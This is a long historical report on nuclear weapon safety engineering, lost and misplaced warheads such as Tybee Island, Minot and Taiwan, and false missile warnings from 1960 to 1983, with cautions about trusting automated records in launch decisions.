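Incompatibility protects that opening by requiring a signal that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. Older safety switches responded to ordinary direct current from the aircraft, which a short circuit could also supply. Wolfgang gives the example of commercial power, whose voltage designers should not use as an arming signal because a downed power line could deliver it. ENDS weapons instead require a complex pattern, which an aircraft breaking up, as at Goldsboro, would not send. Nothing in the weapon stores that pattern until the crew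 deliberately arms the weapon.

Fire is harder to protect against because any barrier will fail if it gets hot enough. Inoperability means that a part the weapon cannot work without must fail before the barrier does, and permanently. Engineers call this the thermal race. Wolfgang compares the barrier to a steel padlock and the essential part to an ice cream bar in the same fire. The ice cream melts long before the lock is soft enough to open, so by the time the barrier fails, the weapon can no longer produce a nuclear detonation.

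Independence means having several safety subsystems that do not fail for the same reason. Wolfgang describes a notional weapon with three, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of failing. In normal conditions all three are intact, and multiplying the probabilities gives one in a billion. In an accident with a downed power line, he assumes one is lost and the other two hold, which gives one in a million. If there is also a fire, the remaining two become unreliable, and safety depends on the essential part having already failed.

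### Permissive action links

Permissive action links are meant to stop a person who has the weapon and wants to use it without permission, which the measures above are not designed to do. These devices prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. In 1961 Sandia Corporation gave examples of what such controls should prevent: a crew acting on faulty local intelligence or misreading a nearby nuclear accident, a saboteur or someone suffering from psychosis setting off a weapon, and foreign forces seizing American weapons stationed with them. Sandia recommended that officials seriously consider coded controls for all weapons on alert and all those with foreign forces. It also warned that an enemy might exploit these controls to disable a significant part of the arsenal.

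A lock's resistance to people is harder to judge than its resistance to fire, because people look for weaknesses. Engineers took a prototype of the first coded switch to the National Security Agency, where specialists tried for about two weeks to pick the code and failed. John Kane, who worked in the same Sandia division as the switch's inventor, then found a way to pick it. When Sandia began larger-scale work on these controls in 1963, it had no performance specification because nobody had defined the threats or the right response to them.

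Sandia's policy was to keep requirements for accident safety separate from those for use control. In 1967 Jack Howard, one of its senior managers, urged Edward Teller to think carefully before changing that policy. A permissive action link is not evidence that a weapon will stay safe in a crash. Neither the link nor the authentication of orders prevents a mistaken launch.

### Arguing for a number nobody can test

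The heads of the three American weapons laboratories objected to numerical requirements as early as 1959. In a memo that Sandia Corporation reprinted, they wrote that enough testing to prove even their target reliability figures was economically infeasible, and that the same was true of safety. They thought it senseless to require a number that nobody could show a weapon had met. They preferred a design goal, which engineers would assess by "the best calculational techniques available".

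Showing by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that a device fails less than once in a million times takes about three million trials without a failure, compared with about 3,000 for a rate of one in 1,000. Wolfgang says that testing to the one-in-a-million standard would use far more parts than anyone would ever make for the weapons themselves. Donnell adds that no number of destructive tests would be enough, because nobody can list all the accidents that might happen.

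The case for one in a billion therefore rests mainly on design. Donnell's rules are that safety features should be few and passive, and should fail safe. A passive feature works without power and without having to detect the accident. If a part stops working because its material melts, engineers can rely on a known melting point and check it on samples, without knowing what started the fire. When there are few such features, engineers can realistically control how each one is made and keep testing samples while the weapon is in service. They use computer models, checked against physical tests, to fill some of the gaps between tests. Software probably has no property like a melting point that engineers could rely on in the same way.

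This is a good argument for each barrier on its own. Getting from one in 1,000 to one in a million or a billion requires multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities, which is valid only if the barriers fail independently. Weaver states this condition and says it becomes harder to meet as a design becomes more complex.

If two barriers each fail in one accident in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail in one accident in a million. If a shared cause defeats both at once in one accident in 10,000, and they fail independently in all other accidents, the probability that both fail is 0.0001 + (0.9999 × 0.001 × 0.001), or about 0.000101. The table also shows what happens if the designers try to compensate.

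| Arrangement | Chance that every barrier fails in an accident |
|---|---|
| Two barriers, fully independent | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two barriers, with the shared cause | About 1 in 9,900 |
| Three barriers, with a shared cause that defeats all three | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Two barriers, each ten times better, with the shared cause | About 1 in 10,000 |

The shared cause makes the pair of barriers about a hundred times less safe, and adding a third barrier or improving the existing ones makes little difference. Testing the barriers one at a time would probably not reveal the problem, because each would fail about 11 times in 10,000 instead of 10. To claim one in a million, the designers would have to show that shared causes arise in fewer than one accident in a million, which is the kind of figure they had used separate barriers to avoid having to prove.

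Designers can deal with the shared causes of failure they know about. Inoperability addresses fire, the most obvious one, because the fire also disables the weapon. Unforeseen causes are more worrying. In December 1964 a B-58 slid off an icy taxiway in Indiana and burned. Its bombs went from extreme cold to intense heat, a combination that Wolfgang says their designers had not anticipated. Sandia Corporation had already warned in 1961 about circuits that are safe individually but dangerous when connected. A manufacturing flaw or a mistaken design assumption could also affect several barriers.

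The one-in-a-billion figure therefore comes from an engineering argument rather than measurement. It is much better supported than the 1950s figures, which relied on untested assumptions about how parts would fail. But such a small figure also depends on a judgement that the designers have thought of every important shared cause of failure.

### How long the fixes took

Almost every weapon in the 1970s stockpile needed changes to meet the new standard fully. Weaver writes that the Defense Department and the laboratories were reluctant to pay for such drastic changes, so ENDS spread mainly as new weapons replaced old ones. The services also worried about reliability, and the Army had opposed an extra switch on missile warheads for that reason in the late 1950s.

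Sandia kept pressing for changes. Stevens lists a 1974 letter that questioned the safety of bombs on quick-reaction alert, a joint stockpile study in 1975 and 1976, and another Sandia initiative in 1977. Yet by 1990, only half the weapons in the stockpile had ENDS, more than two decades after work on it began.

That figure comes from a nuclear weapon safety panel that the House Armed Services Committee set up under the physicist Sidney Drell. *Nuclear weapon safety*, an article on the panel's findings in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that the government would have to modify or retire most of the stockpile to meet the safety criteria for modern weapons. Some weapons lacked the data needed for a credible safety analysis. The panel recommended ENDS for every weapon. For all bombs and cruise missiles carried by aircraft, it also recommended conventional explosive that is harder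 to set off by accident and nuclear cores that resist fire. These two features would reduce the danger of scattered plutonium, which ENDS does not remove.

The end of the Cold War made the task easier, because the stockpile shrank and attention moved from building new weapons to maintaining old ones. In 2012 Wolfgang wrote that all modern weapon systems in the American stockpile followed the ENDS principles. Weaver reports that participants in a weapon safety workshop that year were generally not very worried about existing warheads, and were more worried about command and control and about security. Both men worked at Sandia, which is responsible for much of this safety engineering, and their assurances apply only to American weapons.

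Planners of the B61-12, a modernised bomb, included better versions of the ENDS devices but set aside more substantial safety proposals because of cost and development time. Unforeseen accidents also continued to happen. In 2008 a maintenance crew went to check a faulty sensor in a Minuteman missile silo in Wyoming and found that there had been a fire five days earlier, which nobody had noticed. A battery charger had leaked hydrogen, and a shotgun case and a lot of duct tape had fuelled the fire. It destroyed cables leading to the missile but did not damage the warhead.

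## How do warheads go missing, and how many are still lost?

Safety devices inside a warhead do not prevent it from being lost. Most known losses happened at sea. Others were record-keeping failures, in which the weapon was intact and within reach but the people responsible were wrong about where or what it was.

*Broken Arrows*, an online list of accidents, gives a common figure of six American weapons never recovered, but does not identify them. The table lists the candidates, based mainly on Defense Department summaries that Reese and the Center for Defense Information reproduce.

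| Date and carrier | What is missing | Nuclear core | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1950, B-36 | One bomb, whose explosive detonated on impact | Dummy only | Pacific, off British Columbia |
| November 1950, B-50 | One bomb, whose explosive detonated on impact | None | St Lawrence River, Quebec |
| March 1956, B-47 | No bomb, but two capsules in carrying cases | The capsules themselves | Mediterranean |
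| July 1957, C-124 | Two bombs | None | Atlantic, off New Jersey and Delaware |
| February 1958, B-47 | One bomb | None, on the Air Force's evidence | Off Tybee Island, Georgia |
| September 1959, P-5M | One anti-submarine weapon | None | Off Washington state |
| December 1965, A-4E | One bomb | Almost certainly | Philippine Sea |
| May 1968, USS *Scorpion* | Probably two weapons | Presumably | Atlantic, south-west of the Azores |

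At least three ways of counting from this table give six. Leaving out November 1950 and 1959 gives six accidents. Counting every bomb except the one from November 1950 and whatever was on the *Scorpion* gives six weapons. Leaving out the 1959 weapon and the two bombs that blew up in 1950, and assuming that the *Scorpion* carried two, also gives six weapons.

In total, nine weapons and two loose capsules are still missing. Only about three of the nine weapons had a nuclear core, and that is the better figure if the concern is a usable bomb. A strict count would also need a rule for whether to include parts, such as the uranium component of the second Goldsboro bomb, which crews failed to dig out of waterlogged farmland.

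After the 1956 loss, French troops and Spanish and British naval forces searched for the bomber but found no trace of it or its crew, according to The Broken Arrow Project's *March 10, 1956*.

In 1965 an A-4E attack aircraft rolled off an elevator of the carrier USS *Ticonderoga* with its pilot and a hydrogen bomb. The Defense Department said the accident happened more than 500 miles from land. Researchers who later studied the ship's records placed it about 80 miles from Japan's Ryukyu islands, so the department's statement is true only if "land" means a mainland.

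In its entry for spring 1968, the department states only that details remain classified. The Center for Defense Information linked the entry to the submarine *Scorpion*, which sank with 99 men. A Navy court of inquiry heard 90 witnesses over eleven weeks but could not establish why it sank. The Center thought the submarine's nuclear weapons might have been torpedoes, anti-submarine missiles or both. Later accounts usually describe them as two torpedoes.

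Even the official summaries are inconsistent. In Reese's version, the 1959 patrol aircraft crashed about 100 miles out in the Pacific, while in the Center's it ditched in Puget Sound, an inland waterway. Some records that might settle such questions no longer exist. In 2009, The Black Vault, a website that publishes declassified documents, requested a summary of Navy nuclear weapon accidents. It reports that officials agreed to review the document for release, but told the site in 2015 that they had shredded it.

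### Tybee Island

The bomb lost off Tybee Island is the one case in which people have argued at length about whether a core was aboard. Early on 5 February 1958, a B-47 on a simulated combat mission collided with a fighter. The damaged bomber could not slow down enough to land safely. After three attempts, the crew got permission to drop its Mark 15 hydrogen bomb into the shallow water of Wassaw Sound, to avoid a crash landing with 400 pounds of high explosive aboard. They saw no explosion when the bomb hit the water. Navy and Air Force teams searched three square miles for over nine weeks with hand-held sonar and dragged cables before the Air Force declared the bomb irretrievably lost.

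The doubt about the core comes from a 1966 letter to Congress in which W. J. Howard, a Defense Department official, described the bomb as a complete weapon. The letter became public in the 1990s. Derek Duke, a retired Air Force officer searching for the bomb, gave the letter to his local congressman in August 2000, according to AccessWDUN, and the congressman asked the Air Force to investigate.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Search & Recovery Assessment of the 1958 Savannah, GA B-47 Accident* (2001) examines both ways the bomb could have contained a core. The original Mark 15, the Mod 0, needed a removable capsule, and a custody receipt dated the day before the accident records that there was none. *Nuclear Bomb Dropped in Georgia* adds that, according to the receipt, the Atomic Energy Commission did not "allow any active capsule to be inserted into it at any time". A later version, the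 Mod 2, had its core permanently inside. This bomb could only have been converted during maintenance in July 1956, but the conversion kits were not ready until December 1957, and conversions began in March 1958, a month after the accident.

This is a strong case because the receipt dates from the time of the flight, whereas Howard was writing eight years later. He could be right only if the receipt was false or somebody had converted the bomb before the kits existed. The main weakness is that all the evidence comes from the agencies that lost the bomb, and nobody can check it against the bomb.

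Engineers from Sandia and Los Alamos estimated that the bomb was probably intact, nose down, with its tail 5 to 15 feet below the seabed. Ordinary side-scan sonar does not show buried objects, and a magnetometer needs more iron than the bomb contains. A low-frequency sonar that penetrates the seabed might find it, but would take 12 days to cover a square mile, and the search area could be as large as 20 square miles. The Air Force estimated that a search would cost roughly $1.7 million to $7.5 million. Divers would then have to handle explosives that might detonate, and careless dredging could let seawater into the aquifer that supplies much of coastal Georgia. The Air Force recommended leaving the bomb in place and acknowledged that doubts about it would continue.

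In 2004 a private group reported raised radiation in the area, off Wassaw Island according to AccessWDUN. Duke suggested that the crew might have mistaken one landmark for another when they dropped the bomb. After a new survey, the U.S. Air Force attributed the radiation to natural mineral deposits (*Air Force releases findings of Wassaw Sound survey*). A radiation survey was unlikely to show whether the bomb was there, because several feet of silt would block nearly all the radiation from its uranium.

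### Soviet submarines

The Soviet Union probably lost far more warheads at sea than the United States did, most of them in one submarine. Counts of the Soviet losses are estimates, because the Soviet government published little about what its submarines carried.

The submarine **K-129** sank in the Pacific in 1968 with three ballistic missiles, each carrying a nuclear warhead, and, by most counts, two nuclear torpedoes. *Broken Arrows* dates the loss to 11 April, about a month later than most accounts. In 1974 the CIA used a specially built ship, the *Glomar Explorer*, to raise part of the wreck from about three miles down. The CIA reportedly recovered two nuclear torpedoes, but most of the submarine broke away during the lift.

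**K-8** caught fire and sank in the Bay of Biscay in April 1970. Published counts of its nuclear torpedoes vary, but four is a common figure.

**K-219** accounts for most of the total. An explosion in a missile tube crippled it east of Bermuda in October 1986, and it sank in more than three miles of water. It carried 15 or 16 missiles, most of which probably had two warheads each, so estimates usually range from 30 to 36 warheads, including two on torpedoes.

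**K-278**, the *Komsomolets*, sank in the Norwegian Sea in April 1989 with two nuclear torpedoes. It lies about a mile deep, and scientists have monitored it much more closely than the others. In the mid-1990s Russian crews plugged holes in the torpedo compartment, where seawater had reached the warheads. In 2019 a Norwegian expedition sampled water coming out of a ventilation duct and found radioactive caesium, which came from the reactor and not the warheads, at up to 800,000 times the normal level for that sea. The expedition detected no increase a few metres above the duct.

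These estimates add up to roughly 40 warheads. The wrecks are a long-term contamination problem, but probably a local one, because plutonium dissolves poorly in seawater and tends to stick to sediment. Stealing a warhead from such depths would require a deep-sea recovery ship like the *Glomar Explorer*.

### Lebed's missing bombs

Theft was the concern in 1997, when Alexander Lebed claimed that Russia could not account for dozens of portable nuclear bombs. Lebed, a retired general, had been secretary of Russia's Security Council for a few months in 1996 and said he had ordered an inventory. In May 1997 he told visiting members of the US Congress that his staff had located only 48 of 132 devices. By September he was telling CBS's *60 Minutes* that more than 100 of about 250 were missing.

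Russian officials denied that portable nuclear bombs were missing, but their denials were inconsistent. Some said the country had never made such weapons, while others said every weapon was under secure control. Alexei Yablokov, a former adviser to President Yeltsin, contradicted the first group by saying that portable bombs had been built for the KGB. Such devices are plausible, since the United States had made a nuclear demolition charge that one soldier could carry.

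The claim that they went missing is much weaker. Lebed's figures changed within months, he lost his post soon after the date he gave for the start of the inventory, and no such device has ever turned up. A weapon that can't be found in the records could have been dismantled or moved to another depot rather than stolen, or it might never have existed outside a faulty list. Even if some were lost, small nuclear weapons need their parts replaced regularly, and one neglected since the 1990s would probably not work as designed.

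### Six warheads leave Minot

Ten years after Lebed's interview, the US Air Force lost track of six of its warheads for about a day and a half. It had planned to replace the nuclear warheads on twelve cruise missiles with dummy payloads, then fly the missiles from Minot in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana, six under each wing of a B-52.

According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), the trouble began when munitions staff replaced one of the two pylons (racks of six missiles) scheduled for the flight. They chose a different pylon because its missiles had parts closer to their expiry dates. They changed the movement plan but not the worksheets that crews used from day to day. The worksheets still listed the pylon that staff had replaced, which had not been prepared for the flight and held six missiles with nuclear warheads.

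Spencer, Ludin and Nelson (2012), in *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons*, an Air University study, add detail on what each crew did next:

1. **Breakout crew.** Before anything else happened in the storage building, this crew should have spent about 45 minutes checking every weapon in it. They did not do so properly. Crews at the base had got into the habit of hitching up the trailer while the check was still going on.
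2. **Convoy crew.** They should have confirmed the payloads before towing the missiles away, and did not. The trailer then passed a security checkpoint, where nobody looked because everybody presumed that the load was non-nuclear.
3. **Crew chief.** The aircraft's crew chief signed for the missiles without checking them. At Minot this person had no training in nuclear weapons, whereas Barksdale used somebody who did.
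4. **Load crew.** They attached both pylons to the bomber. At some point in the previous ten years, somebody had removed the check of each missile's safety status from their checklist.
5. **Aircrew.** The radar navigator inspected one missile, which was on the pylon with the dummy payloads, and assumed that the rest were the same.

The bomber flew on 30 August 2007, according to the Board, or 31 August, according to Spencer and colleagues. It then stood unguarded at Barksdale for nine hours. The handling crew that came to collect the missiles followed its checklist, looked through the small window in each one and found the warheads.

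Older practices would have made the mistake harder to make. Nuclear and non-nuclear missiles look the same from outside, and staff had once marked the non-nuclear ones with orange cones and placards on several sides. By 2007, staff at Minot used only a single sheet of paper. The Air Force had also stopped requiring crews to check serial numbers and sign for bomber weapons at each handover, although it kept that rule for land-based missile warheads.

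There was also confusion about the rules. Spencer and colleagues write that no technical order required the crew chief to check missiles on a flight that was supposed to be non-nuclear, but the Defense Science Board found nothing in the checklists to suggest that the requirement changed with the payload. Some of the other crews the board questioned did not think that "verify" meant physically looking.

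The Air Force classed the event as a Bent Spear, the category below Broken Arrow, so counts of nuclear accidents would not normally include it. In an internal report, the Air Force predicted no press interest.

### Missile parts sent to Taiwan

In March 2008 the Pentagon announced that it had mistakenly sent Taiwan four nose-cone assemblies for Minuteman missiles instead of helicopter batteries. The assemblies contained fuses but no nuclear material. Spencer and colleagues trace the error back to February 2005, when a computer program that balances stocks between bases calculated that F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming needed eleven of them. The base had one, so the program automatically ordered ten more.

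Four days after they arrived, an item manager with three months' experience decided that the base had too many and told it to send four to a warehouse in Utah. Staff at Warren put the paperwork inside the container but did not mark the stock number on the outside. The warehouse staff did not open the container and sent no receipt, and nobody at Warren asked why. When the barcode later failed to scan, the warehouse staff arbitrarily picked a stock number, which belonged to a helicopter battery, and relabelled the container to match.

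From then on, the label and the stock number matched, but both were wrong. Admiral Kirkland Donald, who investigated for the defense secretary, found that the shipment left on 1 August 2006 and that the parts were under Taiwanese military control for about 17 months. Spencer and colleagues date the shipment to June. They also report that Taiwan had noticed the error by January 2007 and had to raise it repeatedly before the US government accepted that it had happened.

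The accounting problem extended beyond one container. Some months after the shipment, auditors sampled 21 kinds of missile component and found that the inventory system did not properly account for 20 of them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspectors Had Concerns*. The Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management's *Phase I* (2008) endorsed a new tracking system and judged that it should be able to locate all nuclear-related material at any time.

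### Wrong records and launch control

A bomb on the seabed has little bearing on launch control because nobody can fire it. Its risks are contamination and, in shallow water, theft. The Minot incident is more relevant, although the warheads were probably in no danger of exploding, since the crew did not know they were aboard and nobody sent an arming signal.

Several checks that looked independent all failed at Minot. Suppose that each of the four groups required to verify the payload would miss a wrong one once in a hundred times. If their errors were independent, all four would miss it once in 100 million moves. But the groups all believed that the missiles carried dummies, so each gave the check little attention. This is a common-cause failure, like the shared causes that can defeat several barriers in a warhead, and adding another group with the same belief would have helped very little.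 In a 2011 follow-up review, the Defense Science Board recommended fewer inspections of bomber and missile units (Kristensen, *Defense Science Board*).

Software that compared the movement plan with the worksheets might well have prevented the Minot flight, because the two didn't match. Software would have helped less in Utah after staff relabelled the container, because the label then matched the stock number. In both cases, people found the error only when they looked at the object itself.

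An automated launch system would also depend on records of which of its own side's weapons are ready, out of service or no longer reporting. Designers could easily trust these records more than a radar signal because they come from their own forces. At Minot, the records were wrong for about 36 hours before a crew corrected them by looking through a window. A leader deciding whether to launch on warning has perhaps ten minutes, too little time for anyone to inspect the weapons.

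## How have warning systems reported attacks that were not happening?

Staff can check a record of their own weapons by looking through a window, as the crew at Barksdale did, but they can't see a missile that may be on its way from another continent, so they have to compare one sensor with another. Much of what the public knows about how American officers do this comes from *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), an investigation of two false warnings in June 1980 for the Senate Armed Services Committee.

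The system they described had sensors to detect launches, computers and links to process and distribute the data, and four command posts to judge what the data meant. The command posts were NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado; the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and an alternate centre in Maryland.

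The main safeguard was confirmation by a second type of sensor, which the senators called dual phenomenology. Light that triggers a false alarm in a heat-sensing satellite is unlikely to trigger one in a radar, which tracks solid objects. But radars detect an intercontinental missile later than satellites do, and until a missile would be within radar range, the lack of a radar detection doesn't show that the satellite's warning is false.

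### Seven conferences a day

When a warning came in, the command posts discussed it by telephone at one of three levels. In a missile display conference, duty officers looked at the data together. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started preliminary steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have included the president, but nobody had convened one by the time Hart and Goldwater reported.

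| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 | 147 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Officers held roughly seven routine conferences a day and two a week about a possible threat. The routine ones dealt with harmless launches and other heat sources, or with sensors that operators had moved or reconfigured. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* describes officers repeating the same procedure as other countries launched missiles.

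The 147 "false alarms" reported in the Christian Science Monitor's *Those ICBM false alarms?* were detections that somebody had to evaluate, and the term makes them sound worse than they were. Operators made the satellites sensitive enough not to miss a real launch, so the satellites also picked up natural heat sources that resembled one.

According to NORAD figures that researchers often cite, there were 1,152 conferences about possible threats from 1977 to 1984, with a peak of 255 in 1983, but no threat assessment conference after 1980. But GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, found in 1985 that false events had not stopped despite NORAD's repairs.

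There were five serious false warnings in those 18 months, meaning ones that led to a high-level conference or changed the readiness of forces. All five happened within about eight months. Four led to threat assessment conferences. The fifth was on 6 June 1980. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists a threat assessment conference for that day too, but the White House's same-day memo, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), puts the response below that level, as do Hart and Goldwater. The warning was serious in either case because some bomber crews started their engines.

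### The moon over Norway, October 1960

The first well-known false warning came on 5 October 1960, when the new radar at Thule in Greenland detected what looked like a missile attack, with dozens of missiles on the way, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. The radar was picking up echoes from the moon rising over Norway.

A radar works out distance from the time between sending a pulse and receiving its echo. A pulse takes about two and a half seconds to reach the moon and come back, and by then the radar has sent others. If the computer matches the late echo to a more recent pulse, the moon appears to be a few thousand miles away instead of a quarter of a million. The radar was working properly, but nobody had given the computer a rule for the moon. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, write that automation built on fixed rules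 often does badly in situations the rules do not cover.

Gulf News, citing the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that NORAD went to its "maximum alert level", but that phrase may refer only to the reading on the threat display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, describes a report that officers quickly understood to be false. Neither source mentions bombers or missiles moving.

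The United States had no working network of warning satellites to check the radar against. In the usual telling, an officer at NORAD asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was and learned he was in New York, which made an attack implausible. Engineers later changed the system to reject echoes from the moon.

### Real objects, wrongly read

Two of the five serious warnings of 1979 and 1980 began with something that was really in the sky, or probably was.

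At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. A radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon had indicated, with high confidence, that a submarine had fired a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off the coast. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that it was chilling to hear NORAD repeat its confidence in the system and "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

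Odom thought that, strictly speaking, the duty officer should have called a still higher conference that included Brzezinski and the defense secretary, Harold Brown. The officer held off because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing. Odom added that he could have put the president on the line instantly, but the data would have been too uncertain to support a decision.

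Two days later the cause was still unknown. Odom (1979), in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, wrote that a falling Soviet space object now looked less probable, and that the software should have been able to tell one from a missile anyway. A year later Hart and Goldwater said the cause was a rocket body about to fall out of orbit. They are probably right, since they had more time to investigate, but if so, the software failed to tell the object from a missile, as it was supposed to do.

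In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired several missiles from a submarine near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. The area where one of them might land, known as the threat fan, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) records that Strategic Air Command changed its readiness and that the president's emergency command aircraft began to roll. Five minutes later officers established that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Odom thought that holding the threat assessment conference had been prudent.

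### Exercise data on live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a full-scale Soviet attack. National Security Archive documents put the number of missiles at 1,400. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that the attack was convincing because the missiles appeared to be heading for command centres, bomber bases and missile silos, as they would in a real attempt to disarm the United States. Several command posts also saw the same thing, so it did not look like a local fault. But they all got the data from the same computer, so their agreement was not evidence that the attack was real.

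The attack was a simulation. NORAD was testing software on the computers that also ran its live warning display, and some of the test data reached that display. Press reports said somebody had loaded the wrong tape, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. NORAD's investigators tried for four months to reproduce the failure and could not. In a March 1980 letter, which the Archive has published, their commander left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

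According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the test data reached the live system for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes from the data's first appearance to assess with confidence that no attack was under way. Newspapers usually reported six minutes. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes how officers meanwhile checked the raw satellite data and radars around the country, neither of which showed an attack. NORAD staff later told Senator Hart that almost from the start they had seen a "very high probability" that the warning was false.

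Ten fighters still took off, as did the emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that bomber crews boarded their aircraft and missile crews went on the highest alert, but the *New York Times*, as quoted by Gulf News, said that missile bases went only to a "low level alert". The newspaper's sources seem to have misled it about how far up the chain of command the warning had gone, so its account isn't clearly more reliable.

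Smith writes in *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality* that command centres notified President Carter. This is probably wrong, because Hart asked at the time why nobody had told Carter, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, made the same complaint. In a secret message to Carter, Brezhnev called the false alert "fraught with a tremendous danger". The Americans replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the reply insulting. He also wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that complacency about them disturbed him.

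NORAD had seen the danger of testing on the live system and asked for a separate computer, but its request failed for lack of funds. After November, it got a $16 million test facility outside the mountain.

### A failed chip, June 1980

The new facility was not yet ready when a different part of the system failed in the early hours of 3 June 1980. NORAD kept its lines to the other command posts open by constantly sending them a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. The chip was in the equipment that assembled messages for transmission, after the computers that analysed the sensor data, so NORAD's own screens were normal. Its staff had no display showing what they were sending out.

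At 2:26 a.m. SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. But SAC's rules at the time required its duty officer to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack, so crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The display cleared, and SAC told the crews to shut the engines down and stay aboard. SAC's display then showed land-based missiles coming from the Soviet Union, and later the Pentagon's display showed missiles from submarines.

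Officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. Data from the satellites and the newest coastal radars went to every post directly as well as through NORAD, and the direct displays showed nothing. The numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and they differed from post to post. A fact sheet that Carter read two days later, since published by the National Security Archive, also cites the direct sensor data as a strong sign that the warning was false.

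The forces took longer to return to normal. The president's emergency aircraft taxied into position for take-off and held there. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, mainly to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. But the procedure for such a conference included preparing the Pacific Command's airborne command post. That aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was happening, and it stayed up for several hours.

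NORAD then ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and on the afternoon of 6 June the false warning recurred. SAC crews started their engines again, but this time the president's aircraft did not move. Brown wrote in his report that engineers had since been unable to make the suspected chip fail, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside that line.

The changes that followed dealt with the fault in several ways:

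- NORAD replaced the blank attack warning with an ordinary test message that had no space for missile numbers.
- New software checked that an outgoing message matched what had gone into it.
- NORAD's staff got a display of what they were sending to the other posts, and an alarm when a real warning went out.
- SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

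Until the review was complete, the command centres also kept a secure telephone line open so that officers could contradict the computers at once.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that "in no way" had the United States been close to starting a nuclear war. Starting engines protects bombers from an attack, and sending them to their targets takes many more decisions. But in 1985 GAO told Congress that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators' account is more detailed and fits the recorded movements better, but it leaves out how the Soviet Union might have read an American alert. When journalists asked whether one side's false alert could set off the other's, a defense official would say only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good.

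In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom went beyond repairs and proposed an outside commission, because he did not think the military should review the problem alone. He also wanted forces and command systems that could survive an attack, so that a president could respond when he chose, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

### Brzezinski's telephone call

The best-known story from these months appears in the memoirs of Robert Gates, who had worked on Carter's National Security Council staff and heard it from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski said he would wait for confirmation. Odom called again and said that there were 2,200, an all-out attack. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. One minute before Brzezinski meant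 to call the president, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

Documents that the National Security Archive published in 2020 point to 3 June 1980 as the date of the call to Brzezinski. The alarm that day came at about the right hour, and Odom wrote that he had "monitored the call last night". Gates attributed the alarm to exercise tapes, which would date it to November 1979, but the November alarm came in mid-morning, Washington time, when Brzezinski would hardly have been in bed. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, later moved the call to June because of the documents, but still blames the simulated attack of November. Brzezinski gave another date, 19 November 1979, in a 2013 interview reported in WTXL's *Nuclear false alarm in 1979 could have led to catastrophe*.

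The number 2,200 slightly favours June, because the faulty chip turned zeros into twos, although it could not have produced 250. The rest of the story fits June less well. NORAD told SAC almost immediately that there was no sign of a launch, and every command post soon disbelieved the warning. It is hard to see why Odom would have reported an all-out attack as confirmed, unless he was passing on the display figures from the first minutes. Brzezinski may also have merged memories of several nights, including Odom's four o'clock call the previous October. The documents firmly establish the false warnings, but the claim that Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president seems to rest on his memory alone.

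### Petrov's satellites, September 1983

Three years later a false warning appeared on the Soviet side, and the evidence for what happened is much thinner.

On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the control centre for new Soviet warning satellites. The system showed a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. The accepted explanation is that sunlight had reflected off high clouds into a satellite's sensor. The satellites watched the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rocket's flame would stand out against dark space. That night the sun, the clouds and one satellite happened to line up.

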